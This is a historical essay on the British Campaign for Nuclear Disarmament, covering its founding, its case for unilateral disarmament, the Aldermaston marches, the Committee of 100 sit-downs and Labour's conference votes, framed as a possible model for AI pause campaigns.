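# The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a Model for AI Protest Movements

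## What CND was and what it demanded

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) is a British protest organisation, publicly launched in February 1958. Its central demand was that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. CND comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because some campaigners now want an AI pause, a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, and they look for earlier movements that opposed a technology because it might kill everyone. Protest against the hydrogen bomb is the obvious example, and CND was the main organisation behind it in Britain.

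### Origins and launch

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952, the third country to do so after the United States and the Soviet Union. Public worry grew with the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and at first centred on tests. In March 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people in the West learned that radioactive debris could fall thousands of miles away and lodge in the bones of growing children. Greer (1963), in *Tremble, Dammit!*, an unfriendly history of the movement, traced the British campaign to a few people in north London. One of them, a retired civil servant named Gertrude Fishwick, cycled around the area gathering support. When the government announced in 1956 that it would test a hydrogen bomb, these campaigners set up the National Council for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons Tests and hired an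 organiser, Peggy Duff. The British tests began anyway in May 1957, in a series based on Christmas Island in the Pacific.

The larger aim of giving up the bomb, rather than only stopping tests, took hold in the autumn of 1957, after Aneurin Bevan told the Labour Party conference on 3 October that Britain should not renounce its weapons alone. Bevan was the party's foreign affairs spokesman and the hero of its left wing, and many people had counted on a future Labour government to do what he now rejected. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The novelist and playwright J. B. Priestley responded to both events in the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly. His article, *Britain and the nuclear bombs* (1957), called on Britain to announce that "she has done with it". Readers sent in many letters, most of them in support. One was *Britain and the H-bomb* (1957), by the philosopher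 Bertrand Russell.

Popular accounts usually date CND's first organising committee to that November. The scholarly edition of Russell's letter puts it slightly later. In that account, Kingsley Martin, the editor of the *New Statesman*, held a meeting on 10 December to see whether a national campaign was feasible, and the sponsors met on 16 January 1958 at the London home of Canon John Collins, an Anglican priest. There the council against tests agreed to merge into the new body, bringing an office, some money, its files, Duff and a booking for a public meeting the next month. Collins later called the people at these early meetings the "prima donnas of the campaigning business", according to Spartacus Educational's *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND)*.

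Russell, who was 85 and well known abroad, became president. Collins, who had tried to start a campaign against the hydrogen bomb in 1954, became chairman. He wanted CND to use lawful means to persuade people, above all the Labour Party. Duff, as organising secretary, did the daily work. She had been business manager of *Tribune*, the newspaper of Bevan's supporters, and had then run a campaign against hanging. Collins thought she seemed "thoroughly slapdash" but admitted her results were impressive.

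On 17 February 1958 about 5,000 people filled Central Hall, Westminster, and four overflow halls. Fishwick had died two days before.

The later history has two periods of mass support with a long trough between them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1957 | Britain begins testing hydrogen bombs |
| January–February 1958 | Sponsors found CND and launch it in public |
| 1958 to the early 1960s | First wave: mass support, with marches every Easter |
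| 1960 | CND's conference votes for Britain to leave NATO |
| Mid-1960s to 1979 | Support drains away; national membership, which CND introduced only in the mid-1960s, stays below 5,000 |
| Early to mid 1980s | Second wave: plans to base new American missiles in Europe revive the movement, and membership climbs to roughly 100,000 |
| 2025 | CND still holds annual conferences and still campaigns |

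CND is no longer a household name. *The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament* (Bentley, 2025), a review of Martin Shaw's history of the movement, reports that Shaw said he spelled out the name in the book's title because nobody under fifty knew what the initials stood for.

### The case for going first

CND's first policy differed from the demand that later made it famous. According to Peace News' *How it nearly went wrong for CND* (2018), the policy that the sponsors agreed in January 1958 called for international negotiations. In the meantime, it asked Britain to stop patrol flights by nuclear bombers, end hydrogen bomb tests, halt work on missile bases, and refuse to supply nuclear weapons to other countries. Britain would take these limited steps but keep its bomb. The policy was close to multilateral disarmament, in which several countries reduce their weapons under a binding agreement.

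The crowd at Central Hall wanted more than the four points. The historian A. J. P. Taylor described what a hydrogen bomb does and asked who in the audience would press the button, and nobody answered. Speakers dropped the four points and called for unilateral disarmament, which means giving up one's own weapons without waiting for others to do the same. The executive committee at first tried to pull its speakers back to the agreed text, and on 28 February *Peace News*, a pacifist weekly, warned that doing so would destroy the campaign. The executive gave way. Donnelly's *CND* quotes a policy statement dated February 1958, so either the change came very fast or the dating is loose. Under the statement, Britain must "renounce unconditionally the use or production of nuclear weapons" and must not let anyone else use them in its defence. It must also work for a general disarmament treaty and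 invite other nations, especially those without the bomb, to join in its renunciation.

So negotiation stayed in the programme. What changed was the order: Britain would act, and then it would talk.

The fullest early defence of that order is CND's *Sanity or Suicide?*, a sixpenny question-and-answer pamphlet, undated but from about 1959, which members of the executive had approved. It argued first that the bomb did nothing for Britain. Six hydrogen bombs on the main cities would kill at least ten million people at once and perhaps another ten million within weeks, and bombing Russia in return would not help the survivors. A threat to retaliate was therefore a threat of national suicide, which the Russians could reasonably treat as a bluff. The pamphlet noted that R. A. Butler, a senior minister, had refused to say on television whether he would launch hydrogen bombs if a Russian army attacked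 Greece, and that nobody in the West had suggested using the bomb when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956. It also argued that the weapons made Britain a target in the first hour of any war and increased the risk of an accidental war, started by a misread radar screen or a bomber off course.

People could support CND's demands without being pacifists, and CND took care to say so. Its pacifist members worked with many people who still thought that fighting Hitler had been right.

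Britain was the only middle-sized power with a hydrogen bomb, and if it needed one, then by the same logic so did others. The pamphlet named France, West Germany, Switzerland and China as likely to follow, and after them "all kinds of small nations". Russell feared that sooner or later a lunatic would govern one of these states, and that the rest of the world would then have to submit or perish. He also saw a diplomatic use for giving up Britain's bomb. In a letter to Martin, he proposed that Russia and America agree to keep everyone else from having hydrogen bombs, as a first step towards abolishing their own. If Britain had given up its bomb, it could back such a deal without asking for an exception.

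Renouncing the bomb was also meant to persuade others. Priestley thought the gesture would have force because Britain would make it by choice, as "a country that can make H-bombs but decides against them". CND's plan was for Britain to win the support of countries outside the two blocs and propose a United Nations resolution urging the two great powers to disarm. CND expected the resolution to pass, and a power that ignored it would then risk losing allies, earning the contempt of neutral states and facing public opposition at home. The pamphlet argued that even if neither power disarmed, Britain would be no worse off, because the bomb had been a danger to it all along.

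That last answer means the case depended entirely on the opening claim that the bomb gave no protection, and not on the example working. The step about the spread of weapons is harder to judge, because Britain never renounced the bomb and nobody knows what other governments would have done if it had. France's drive for a bomb under Charles de Gaulle was well advanced by 1959 and had a good deal to do with French standing in the world, so a British gesture seems unlikely to have stopped it. It might have swayed a smaller country that was still undecided.

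### Bevan's objection and CND's reply

The best-known statement of the case against all this came before CND existed, in Bevan's speech of October 1957. He disliked the bomb, and Time's *Ready for Power*, a report on the conference, recalled that he had once called it "madness" and a "crime" for Britain to explode one. But he said the motion before the conference would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". The phrase is better remembered than his reasoning, which was about influence. If America and Russia went to war, "this country would be poisoned together with the rest of mankind", whether or not it had weapons of its own. He thought Britain needed some influence over those two governments, and that the bomb and the alliances tied up with it provided this. In a passage that Priestley quoted to attack it, Bevan added that without Britain in the middle, the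 smaller nations would turn to Washington or Moscow for protection.

A letter Bevan wrote three weeks later shows how narrow the disagreement was. According to the catalogue summary in the National Library of Wales' *Aneurin Bevan, House of Commons*, he regretted that people had misunderstood the speech, favoured a unilateral halt to tests, and insisted that the American and Russian bombs had to go as well as the British one. He said Britain could repudiate its bomb as a last resort if American policy did not shift. Bevan wanted to keep the bomb as a bargaining tool, while Priestley wanted Britain to give it up first because he thought it gained the country nothing.

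The other half of the objection was that Britain needed nuclear weapons for protection. Time reported that the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, reminded the Commons of Russia's "incomparably larger forces". On this view, nuclear weapons made up for the West's smaller armies, and a Britain that gave them up would face Soviet pressure without a deterrent while both superpowers kept their arsenals.

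CND had a good answer on influence. Its pamphlet cited the Suez crisis of 1956, when American opposition forced Britain to abandon a war against Egypt, and argued that a country that could not fight Egypt without American consent would not use a nuclear deterrent against Russia on its own. CND also argued that Britain had recognised the communist government of China for ten years without persuading Washington to do the same, and that India, which had no bomb, had more influence in world debates. CND also had an answer to the case for waiting until the great powers agreed. They had failed to do so for years because neither would accept the slightest disadvantage, and Britain had so far behaved the same way.

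The same pamphlet contained two claims that are in some tension: that Britain had too few bombs to impress other countries, and that giving them up would impress nearly all of them. CND reconciled these coherently by distinguishing military power from moral standing. Its example was India, though the comparison is imperfect because India had never had a bomb to give up.

CND gave more ground on protection. Priestley conceded that Britain would have "no deterrent to a nuclear threat" and would be choosing insecurity. The pamphlet argued that the West could match Russia's conventional forces if it chose to, and that a hostile population of fifty million would be daunting to occupy. In the worst case, it preferred Soviet rule to extinction, because empires soften and fall apart but extinction is permanent. A later regional pamphlet, CND's *Communism or Nuclear War*, written by Terence Heelas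 in about 1964, compared the risks. It argued that a nation could be defeated and still survive if older kinds of deterrence failed, but that nuclear deterrence had to work every time, so even 99 per cent reliability was not enough. Heelas also judged that the danger of an unintended war was growing while the danger of Soviet attack was shrinking.

This is the strongest form of CND's case, but it does not fully answer Bevan's argument. The accident Heelas feared would most likely begin between America and Russia, and British renunciation would leave nearly all of the weapons on both sides in place. Britain might become a lower-priority target, but it would still get the fallout. How much safer renunciation made anyone therefore depended on whether other governments would follow, which was the part of the argument with the least evidence.

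### Leaving NATO

The February 1958 statement went well beyond Britain's own bomb by demanding that the country also refuse the use of nuclear weapons "by others in her defence". This called into question Britain's membership of NATO, the military alliance led by the United States, because NATO's plans relied on American nuclear weapons. The British government said in its 1958 defence policy that the West would have to answer even a major conventional attack with them.

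CND at first hedged on whether Britain should stay in NATO. Priestley had written only that nuclear commitments to the alliance would need to be "sharply adjusted". The 1959 pamphlet said that Britain should ask the Americans to take their bombers and missiles away, because otherwise it would be sheltering behind weapons it condemned. It also said that Britain could stay in NATO only if the alliance went back to being a simple agreement for mutual help.

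In 1960 Stuart Hall, a young Jamaican-born writer and the founding editor of *New Left Review*, argued in a discussion pamphlet for CND's London region that Britain should leave NATO. According to Kate Hudson, CND's general secretary from 2010 to 2024, Hall said that British bombs and American bases were both parts of one NATO strategy, and that a campaign that opposed them without opposing the strategy would "fail to come to grips with the source of the danger". He rejected Labour's claim that Britain restrained its allies from inside NATO, because Britain had given in on every important issue. If it left, he argued, Britain could become a rallying point for countries that belonged to neither bloc. CND's conference that year passed the London region's motion for withdrawal.

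The logic is hard to fault. Anyone who thinks it wrong to threaten millions of civilians with death does not escape the problem by having an ally make the threat. But politically the demand was harder to support. Duff, in a remark that Hudson repeats, said it now amounted to a "revolution" in British foreign and defence policy, and a person could easily dislike the British bomb without wanting that. Worsley, a supporter, accepted the step from rejecting the bomb to rejecting nuclear alliances in his essay *Revolution of the Third World*, written in about 1961, but complained that it was still only a protest against something. People reasonably asked what would replace NATO. Worsley, like Hall, looked to the non-aligned countries, most of them in Asia and Africa.

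In a 2025 essay Shaw, an emeritus professor of international relations, calls NATO a "consistent source of difficulty" for the movement over the decades. During the second wave, in the 1980s, the urgent task was to stop new American missiles in five NATO countries. This meant working with people across Western Europe, and CND's insistence that Britain leave the alliance threatened to make that harder. The Alternative Defence Commission suggested a compromise in which Britain would stay in NATO while moving towards a defence without nuclear weapons. Labour came round to a similar position, which was not far from what CND itself had said in 1959.

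Shaw now thinks that Britain acting alone is politically unviable after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CND has not changed its position, and in its annual conference resolutions it named NATO's expansion as the main threat of war in Europe (CND, 2025).

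## Marches, lobbying and civil disobedience

Only a government could give up the bomb, and the Conservative government did not intend to, so CND's supporters had to put pressure on politicians. They disagreed about how. The leaders began by lobbying the Labour Party and later accepted marching. They never accepted breaking the law, although many of their members did.

### Collins's plan

Collins took his plan from the campaign against hanging. He had sat on its steering committee, and several other members of CND's executive had worked for it. Milan Rai, the editor of *Peace News*, described the anti-hanging campaign in an essay for ZNetwork as a brief publicity and lobbying operation that ran from 1955 to 1957. It pushed the government into passing the Homicide Act, which limited the death penalty without ending it. Once the organisers saw that this government would go no further, they closed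 the campaign and waited for an election.

CND was supposed to work through a small committee of eminent people, who would change Labour's policy. The next Labour government would then carry out the new policy. This plan did not require a mass membership, but Labour MPs and union leaders had to trust CND, which is why Collins cared so much that it should look respectable and stay within the law.

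Lobbying individual MPs suited the campaign against hanging better than it suited CND. MPs had usually voted on the death penalty by conscience, so campaigners could win them over one at a time, whereas party leaders decided defence policy. When Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in October 1960, its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, made clear that he would ignore the decision, and the next conference reversed it.

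### The Easter marches

CND's best-known activity began with a different organisation, the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, a small group of pacifists who followed Gandhi. They believed in direct action, which means obstructing what they opposed instead of asking others to stop it. A forerunner of the group had sat down outside the War Office in January 1952 and had twice taken a coach to demonstrate at Aldermaston, the Berkshire site where Britain developed its warheads.

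According to Peace News' *How PN helped give birth to the peace symbol and other stories* (2018), a memoir by one of the organisers, the Aldermaston march grew out of a failed voyage. Harold Steele, a Quaker, had tried to hire a boat in Japan and sail to Christmas Island to stop the 1957 hydrogen bomb test, but the test went ahead before he could get there. At a meeting to welcome him home, Hugh Brock, then editor of *Peace News*, proposed a four-day walk from London to Aldermaston the following Easter. Churches and Quaker meeting houses along the route offered places to sleep, jazz bands offered to play, and the London Co-operative Society supplied sandwiches.

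CND's executive agreed to publicise the march but said that it could not be "very closely involved", according to CND's *Marchers pass through London on the way to Aldermaston in 1958*. The organisers expected about 300 people. But around 4,000 set out from Trafalgar Square to walk the 52 miles, according to CND's *Demonstrators in Trafalgar Square before the first march in 1958*, and the marchers covered the last mile in silence.

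The marchers carried a new symbol. The artist Gerald Holtom designed it on 21 February 1958, according to his own account in an article reprinted by the US Congress's research service (LRS, 1970). The lines inside the circle combine the semaphore signals for N and D, for nuclear disarmament. In a 1973 letter to Brock, quoted in the University of Bradford's *Nuclear Disarmament Symbol Drawings*, Holtom wrote that the design also began as a drawing of himself in despair, with his palms stretched outwards and downwards, which he then reduced to lines. He later noticed that the symbol made a tree of life when turned upside down, and that its arms then signalled U, for unilateral. The manager of the bookshop below the committee's office told a committee member that the design would never catch on, but CND adopted it later that year.

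In 1959 CND took over the march and reversed the route, so that it ran from Aldermaston to London. CND's *Marchers outside the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Aldermaston, 1958* explains that the leaders wanted to carry their message to the people who made policy. The new route also made the march bigger, because Londoners could join for the last few miles. An informal survey that year found that over 40 per cent of the marchers were under 21. The executive, still nervous about appearances, banned political banners and told people not to wear anything distracting.

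The marches were meant to show politicians how many people cared, and they gave local groups something to organise around. By the spring of 1960 CND had 500 adult groups, 160 youth groups and 100 college groups, according to *‘If at first you don’t succeed ...’* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981), a history from the Marxist journal *International Socialism*. That history also has the fullest run of attendance figures. Other counts come from CND itself, the BBC's *Thousands protest against H-bomb* for 1960, the later left-wing pamphlet *CND 1958-65*, and *Committee of 100* (2025), a retrospective by the socialist writer Phil Hearse.

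| Easter | Walking | At the final rally |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | About 4,000 set out | CND: about 8,000; Bulkeley and colleagues: 10,000 |
| 1959 | Thousands | CND: 20,000; Bulkeley and colleagues: 15,000 to 20,000 |
| 1960 | CND: 40,000 reached London | CND: up to 100,000; BBC: at least 60,000; Bulkeley and colleagues: estimates from 30,000 to 100,000 |
| 1961 | Bulkeley and colleagues: 20,000 set out | Bulkeley and colleagues: 150,000; *CND 1958-65*: about 100,000 |
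| 1962 | No figure | Bulkeley and colleagues: as many as in 1961 |
| 1963 | Fewer than in 1962 | Still very large, but no agreed figure |
| 1964 | One day only | Bulkeley and colleagues: 10,000 to 20,000; Hearse: about 10,000 |

The writer Trevor Beeson, quoted by Spartacus Educational, gave a much lower range of 7,000 to 20,000 for the whole series. He probably counted people who walked most of the way but not those who came for the speeches. The largest figures may be too high, since in 1960 the organisers claimed at least 100,000 while the BBC would vouch for only 60,000. But the sources agree that the marches grew quickly until 1961, stayed large for a year or two and had collapsed by 1964.

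### Russell against Collins

After the first march, the Direct Action Committee picketed Aldermaston and persuaded a handful of workers to leave their jobs there. In December 1958 its members sat down at North Pickenham in Norfolk, where builders were preparing a base for American Thor missiles. Collins denounced them, as did Stephen Swingler, a Labour MP who sympathised with the cause but complained of "pacifists making martyrs of themselves" (Shaw, 2025, *The left and CND*).

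CND's members were less hostile to direct action than its leaders. At the conference of March 1959, a motion approving the North Pickenham action failed by only 109 votes to 77, after the leaders had threatened to resign together if it passed. In January 1960, after magistrates jailed seven organisers of another sit-down for two months, sympathy for them was so strong that Collins himself led a lawful march to the base in support. That year's conference agreed that CND members could take part in direct action.

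Russell was president of CND and also supported the Direct Action Committee. By 1960 he wanted civil disobedience on a much larger scale, with thousands of people openly breaking the law without violence, and accepting arrest, to press a political demand. He gave his reasons in *Civil disobedience* (1961). The *New Statesman* published it the day before the first big sit-down but told readers that the magazine disagreed with him.

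Russell first answered the objection that nobody may break the law in a democracy. The Allies had punished Germans for obeying atrocious orders, and he saw no reason why an elected government could not give such orders too. Voters could correct a government only if they knew the facts, and he thought officials and newspapers were keeping the facts about nuclear weapons from them. The prime minister had said there would be no war by accident, although observers had already mistaken the moon and flights of geese for Russian missiles.

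Russell also made a practical argument that CND had done valuable work, but the press was "becoming used to its doings", so the movement needed actions that newspapers were sure to report. He added that ordinary people felt powerless, and that if everyone who disapproved of the government's policy broke the law together, the government would have to give way.

Protest can work by attracting publicity or by forcing a government to give way. A sit-down can make the news with a thousand people and some arrests, but forcing a government to give way takes far more. Russell mostly saw civil disobedience as a way to get publicity. He called it "a method of propaganda", in a remark that CND quotes, and in a letter of December 1960, listed in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 27181*, he wrote that the criterion was "the effect on public opinion".

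Collins thought the plan "the greatest possible mistake". CND was making good progress by legal means, and the Labour conference was about to vote. Russell made things worse by not telling him. Collins heard of the new group from the publisher Victor Gollancz, who had been invited to join. Another invitation went astray, and the *Evening Standard* printed it on the eve of the conference. CND's leaders rebuked Russell, and he resigned as president that October.

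The Committee of 100 held its first meeting on 22 October 1960. The idea came from Ralph Schoenman, a young American who became Russell's secretary, and the members included the playwrights John Osborne, Shelagh Delaney and Arnold Wesker. Listing a hundred names was partly meant to deter the police, according to MayDay Rooms' *Committee of 100*. Many of the celebrities never returned after the first meeting. The Committee's working rule was that nobody would sit down until at least 2,000 people had pledged in writing to do so.

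At their conference in March 1961, CND's members reaffirmed legal methods for CND itself but congratulated both direct action groups, and called the different forms of protest "three techniques in a united attack" on preparations for nuclear war. CND still takes this view.

### The sit-downs of 1961

On 18 February 1961 the Committee sat down outside the Ministry of Defence in London. Bulkeley and colleagues count 1,200 people sitting on the pavement and another 3,000 on a supporting march. Rai says perhaps 4,000 sat down, which seems to combine the two groups. The police arrested nobody. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), Russell recalled hearing that the government had asked the fire brigade to turn its hoses on the crowd and that the firemen had refused. He went home happy, but complained the next day that the movement did not want the police to tolerate it for ever.

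On 29 April, when over 2,000 people sat down near Parliament, the police made more than 800 arrests. Some activists hoped to fill the prisons until the government could not cope, but this required people to refuse to pay their fines, and most paid. Meanwhile, 35 members of the Direct Action Committee walked for seven weeks to Holy Loch in Scotland, the base for American submarines carrying Polaris missiles. About 2,000 people joined the final march there, and 70 tried to board a supply ship. The fines left the Direct Action Committee £650 in debt, and it disbanded that summer.

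The Committee's biggest protest was on 17 September. The authorities refused to let the Committee use Trafalgar Square, and Russell warned in a letter to *The Times*, reproduced by Lehman College, that closing legal outlets would drive hesitant people to break the law. A court then used a statute of 1361 to order the leading members to promise good behaviour. Thirty-two refused and went to prison, most of them for a month. Russell, who was 89, received two months, which the court cut to a week on medical grounds.

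The Spectator's *Russell's Square* (1961), published two days before the demonstration, suggested that the authorities had no idea where trouble would break out. About 12,000 people came, some of them to defend civil liberties as much as to oppose the bomb. The police arrested 1,314 people there and another 351 at Holy Loch.

The Committee had held its earlier London sit-downs to get newspaper coverage, but for 9 December it planned to walk on to several air bases at once and stop them working. Its main target was the American base at Wethersfield in Essex, where it called for 50,000 people. The government brought in 5,000 RAF personnel and 900 police, fenced the whole perimeter and, the day before the action, arrested six organisers under the Official Secrets Act. About 2,200 people sat down across the country, including around 600 at Wethersfield, and the police arrested some 850. CND gives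 a total turnout of 7,000, which probably includes people who marched in support.

The trial of the six opened on 12 February 1962, according to Past Tense's *Today in legal history* (2017). The five men received eighteen months each, and Helen Allegranza, the only woman, received twelve.

### Decline

The Committee never recovered its numbers. When Pat Arrowsmith, who had organised the first Aldermaston march, proposed returning to Wethersfield in force, her colleagues voted her down by 32 to 12. In 1962 they replaced the original body with regional committees, over the protests of several veterans. The University of Bradford's *Papers of Mary Ringsleben Relating to the Committee of 100* records that the north-east committee was dormant by the end of the year. The Committee cancelled a sit-down planned for that September because, with a week to go, it had only 3,900 of the 7,000 pledges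 it wanted.

Russell left the Committee in January 1963. At Easter a group called Spies for Peace published the government's secret plans for running the country from regional bunkers after a nuclear attack. Thousands of people left the Aldermaston march to look at one of the bunkers, while Collins condemned the leak on television. Walter (1988), in *The Spies for Peace and after*, called it one of the movement's most successful actions, but he was not neutral, since he had belonged to the group. The Committee took up other causes, including democracy in Greece. Its London branch disbanded in January 1968 and the national body disbanded that autumn.

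### Did breaking the law help?

Civil disobedience brought attention. At the end of the 1961 Easter march, when at least 100,000 people had gathered in London, Schoenman led about 500 of them to the American embassy. According to Bulkeley and colleagues, the next day's coverage was all about the sit-down and the arrests. This supports both Russell's point that marches were losing their news value and Collins's objection to a few hundred people speaking for everyone else.

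Bulkeley and colleagues reject the claim that law-breaking destroyed CND, and argue that it made the marches of 1961 and 1962 larger. The dates only partly support them. The 1961 march took place at Easter, in early April, before any of the mass arrests, so the arrests had little to do with that year's record crowd. The 1962 march is better evidence, because it was just as large after a full year of sit-downs and prison sentences. This makes it hard to believe that the Committee was driving marchers away.

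Shaw judges that the Committee was the driving force of the movement from 1961 to 1963. He argues that it gained momentum because Labour's reversal had left CND's executive without a working strategy. That seems right for 1961. Gaitskell had promised to fight unilateralism before the Committee held its first sit-down, so the Committee can hardly have caused the reversal. Shaw's judgment is generous for 1963, because by then the Committee had drawn too few people to its own sit-down and had lost Russell.

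The results were poor by Russell's own test. About 30 per cent of the public supported unilateral disarmament in 1960, and support fell while the Committee was at its most active. The building of the Berlin Wall in the same period probably contributed to the fall, but the sit-downs clearly did not win people round. One leading member admitted at the end of 1961 that the Committee had become "a public spectacle", put on for people who were not on its side. When Collins resigned as CND chairman in 1964, he said that not all publicity was good publicity and blamed the Committee for years of quarrelling.

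The damage to the activists is easier to see. Hearse, looking back in 2025, describes a stalemate in which each action had to outdo the last, but only a limited number of people were willing to be arrested. Courts also made many of those convicted promise to stay away from protests for a year, Hearse adds. Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 former members for *'Fill the jails'* and found that many had put their education on hold for the campaign.

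In *On Mass Politics and Direct Action*, Shaw (2026) recalls that he was too young for the sit-downs of 1961 but joined Committee activists in occupying the Greek embassy in 1967. He received a suspended sentence, while Michael Randle, one of the six from the Wethersfield trial, went to prison because of his earlier convictions. Penalties therefore grew heaviest for the activists the movement most needed. Shaw also credits the Committee's sit-downs as one model for the first student sit-in at a British university, at the London School of Economics that same year. He was much less happy when a small group later took crowbars to the college's security gates, because he feared most students would stop supporting them.

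Rai thinks Russell and Collins shared a mistake that their quarrel obscured. Both treated the bomb, like hanging, as a policy that enough pressure could end, when in his view it was close to the core of British power. He borrows a rule from the linguist and activist Noam Chomsky that civil disobedience works when the policy matters only marginally to the people in charge and a large part of the public already thinks it wrong. Britain's rulers cared a great deal about the bomb, and even at its peak CND had persuaded fewer than a third of the public.

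## What CND changed and what it did not

### Labour's two votes

Collins's plan to win over the Labour Party worked for one year. The party voted for unilateral disarmament at Scarborough in October 1960, then reversed that decision at Blackpool in 1961 by more than two to one.

Each trade union cast a single block vote on behalf of all the members it had affiliated to the party, and a few officials and delegates decided which way it went, so the result could swing twice without millions of people changing their minds. The transport workers' union had a million votes and the engineers' union about 700,000, while all the local parties together had just over a million. *Labour and the Bomb* (Harris, Kincaid and colleagues, 1962) gives the totals for each year.

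| Conference | Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Unilateral disarmament | 781,000 | 5,836,000 |
| 1958 | Unilateral disarmament | 890,000 | 5,611,000 |
| 1960 | Engineers' unilateralist motion | 3,303,000 | 2,896,000 |
| 1960 | Transport workers' unilateralist motion | 3,282,000 | 3,239,000 |
| 1960 | The leadership's defence policy | 3,042,000 | 3,339,000 |
| 1961 | Transport workers' unilateralist motion | 1,891,000 | 4,309,000 |
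| 1961 | The leadership's defence policy | 4,526,000 | 1,756,000 |

Small union meetings decided how large blocks of votes were cast. According to Brivati (1992), in *The Campaign for Democratic Socialism 1960-1964*, the engineers backed unilateralism by 38 votes to 14 and the railwaymen by 39 to 38. The railwaymen's one-vote majority committed 272,000 votes at Scarborough, where the transport workers' motion passed by only 43,000. Frank Cousins, the transport workers' leader, persuaded his union to cast its million votes for unilateralism although it had no mandate to do so.

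Harris and colleagues give CND little credit for the result. They attribute the union votes to an earlier campaign against German rearmament and to anger with Gaitskell, who had lost the 1959 election and then tried to rewrite Clause Four, the party's commitment to public ownership. They supported CND, so they had no obvious reason to belittle it, though as Marxists they thought it too middle-class. The conference agendas support their account. Unilateralist motions rose only from 102 in 1958 to about 120 in 1960, while the vote for unilateralism almost quadrupled. The local parties that took a side in 1960 backed Gaitskell by two to one. CND gave discontented people a cause and arguments, but it did not control the votes and could not keep them.

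Gaitskell lost at Scarborough by much less than predicted. His speech, in which he promised to "fight and fight and fight again", won over many delegates who were still free to choose. His supporters then launched the Campaign for Democratic Socialism. Its organiser, Bill Rodgers, kept lists of union delegates and how each was likely to vote, and wrote speeches for sympathetic members of Cousins's own union. Brivati, who worked from the group's files, judges that the group had significant influence in key unions but was never the decisive factor.

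A compromise policy statement of February 1961 also helped. It was vague about NATO, which let unions change sides without much embarrassment. Cousins himself voted for it in committee. That spring the shopworkers and the engineers, who had over a million votes between them, returned to supporting the leadership. NZPA-Reuter's *H-Bomb Ban* called the engineers' decision on 4 May the unilateralists' third setback in a week.

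By this time the two sides disagreed less about Britain's bomb than about NATO. The leadership's own 1960 policy was that Britain would stop being an independent nuclear power. The 1961 conference that restored Gaitskell's policy also condemned the American Polaris base, by 3,611,000 votes to 2,739,000. Harris and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 1958, when motions against bases did much better than motions against nuclear defence itself. None of this bound a Labour government, and Harold Wilson, who became prime minister in 1964, kept the Polaris submarines that the Conservatives had ordered for Britain.

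### At the ballot box

After the defeat at Blackpool, some CND members gave up on Labour and decided to stand for Parliament themselves. Pat Arrowsmith, the actress Vanessa Redgrave and others founded the Independent Nuclear Disarmament Election Committee in April 1962, without CND's endorsement. It fought two seats at the 1964 general election, Bromley and Twickenham, and won 1,534 votes in all. A successor group won 163 votes at the 1966 election.

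These are very poor results, but they are weak evidence of what people thought of the bomb. About three-quarters of CND's supporters voted Labour, and they had no reason to help a Conservative win by backing a candidate with no chance. The results do show that hardly anyone would put nuclear disarmament above the choice of a government.

Labour tested the policy at the 1983 general election under Michael Foot, who had spoken at CND's launch in 1958. The party's conference had voted for unilateral disarmament in autumn 1982 by nearly five million votes to nearly two million. Because the majority was over two-thirds, party rules required the commitment to go into the programme from which the leaders drew up the manifesto. At the election, Labour won less than 28 per cent of the vote, its worst share since the First World War.

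The policy was probably a handicap. Support for unilateralism was 31 per cent in September 1982 and 21 per cent the following January, and over the years it has stayed around a quarter of the public. But Labour had other troubles in 1983. Margaret Thatcher's government had just won the Falklands war, and a group of senior Labour politicians, including Rodgers, had left in 1981 to found the Social Democratic Party, which split the opposition vote. Their reasons included Europe, the party's internal rules and Labour's turn towards unilateralism. So the policy may have lost Labour as many votes through the split as through voters who disliked it directly, though nobody can reliably measure either effect. Labour lost again in 1987, dropped the policy in 1989, and still lost in 1992.

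### The test ban

CND had wanted an end to nuclear tests from the beginning. This goal was mostly met in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

One reason to give protesters some credit is that the treaty covered the tests that spread fallout, which had frightened people into joining the movement. The sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that the treaty followed a large international campaign against testing, and that governments have often used arms control to manage opposition at home as well as the arms race abroad.

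There are other explanations for the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. They also hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb. The treaty exempted underground tests partly because negotiators could not agree on inspections, so its terms do not prove that public fear of fallout produced it. CND was also past its peak by then, and it was one movement among many. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists others in the United States, Japan, West Germany and France. Worldwide protest probably made a test ban more attractive to governments. CND's share of the credit must be small, though Britain did take part in the talks.

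The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Meyer notes that the number of tests went up after 1963, because the powers moved them underground. The treaty did remove the arms race's most alarming symptom, and he thinks this is typical of how such movements end. A mass movement forms around a simple demand. When governments appear to be dealing with the problem, whether or not they have solved anything, the demand loses its urgency and the coalition becomes harder to hold together.

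That explains part of CND's decline, but the decline started before the treaty. A Gallup poll six months after the Cuban crisis found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957, and the Easter march of 1963 was already smaller than the previous year's. People may have concluded from Cuba that the leaders could manage a crisis. From the mid-1960s the Vietnam war drew away many of the remaining activists. By 1967 CND had only 1,500 national members.

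### The missiles of the 1980s

In December 1979 NATO decided to place new American nuclear missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. The Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe, and NATO paired its decision with an offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The American weapons were cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft, and the faster Pershing II. Shaw notes that the idea came from European leaders such as West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, when many governments were anxious to keep the Americans committed to Europe.

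CND's national membership grew from 4,287 in 1979 to 20,000 in 1981 and 50,000 in 1982, and continued to grow after that. But local groups and a new international campaign, European Nuclear Disarmament (END), responded to the missiles before CND did. In 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson drafted END's founding appeal, which called for a Europe independent of both superpowers.

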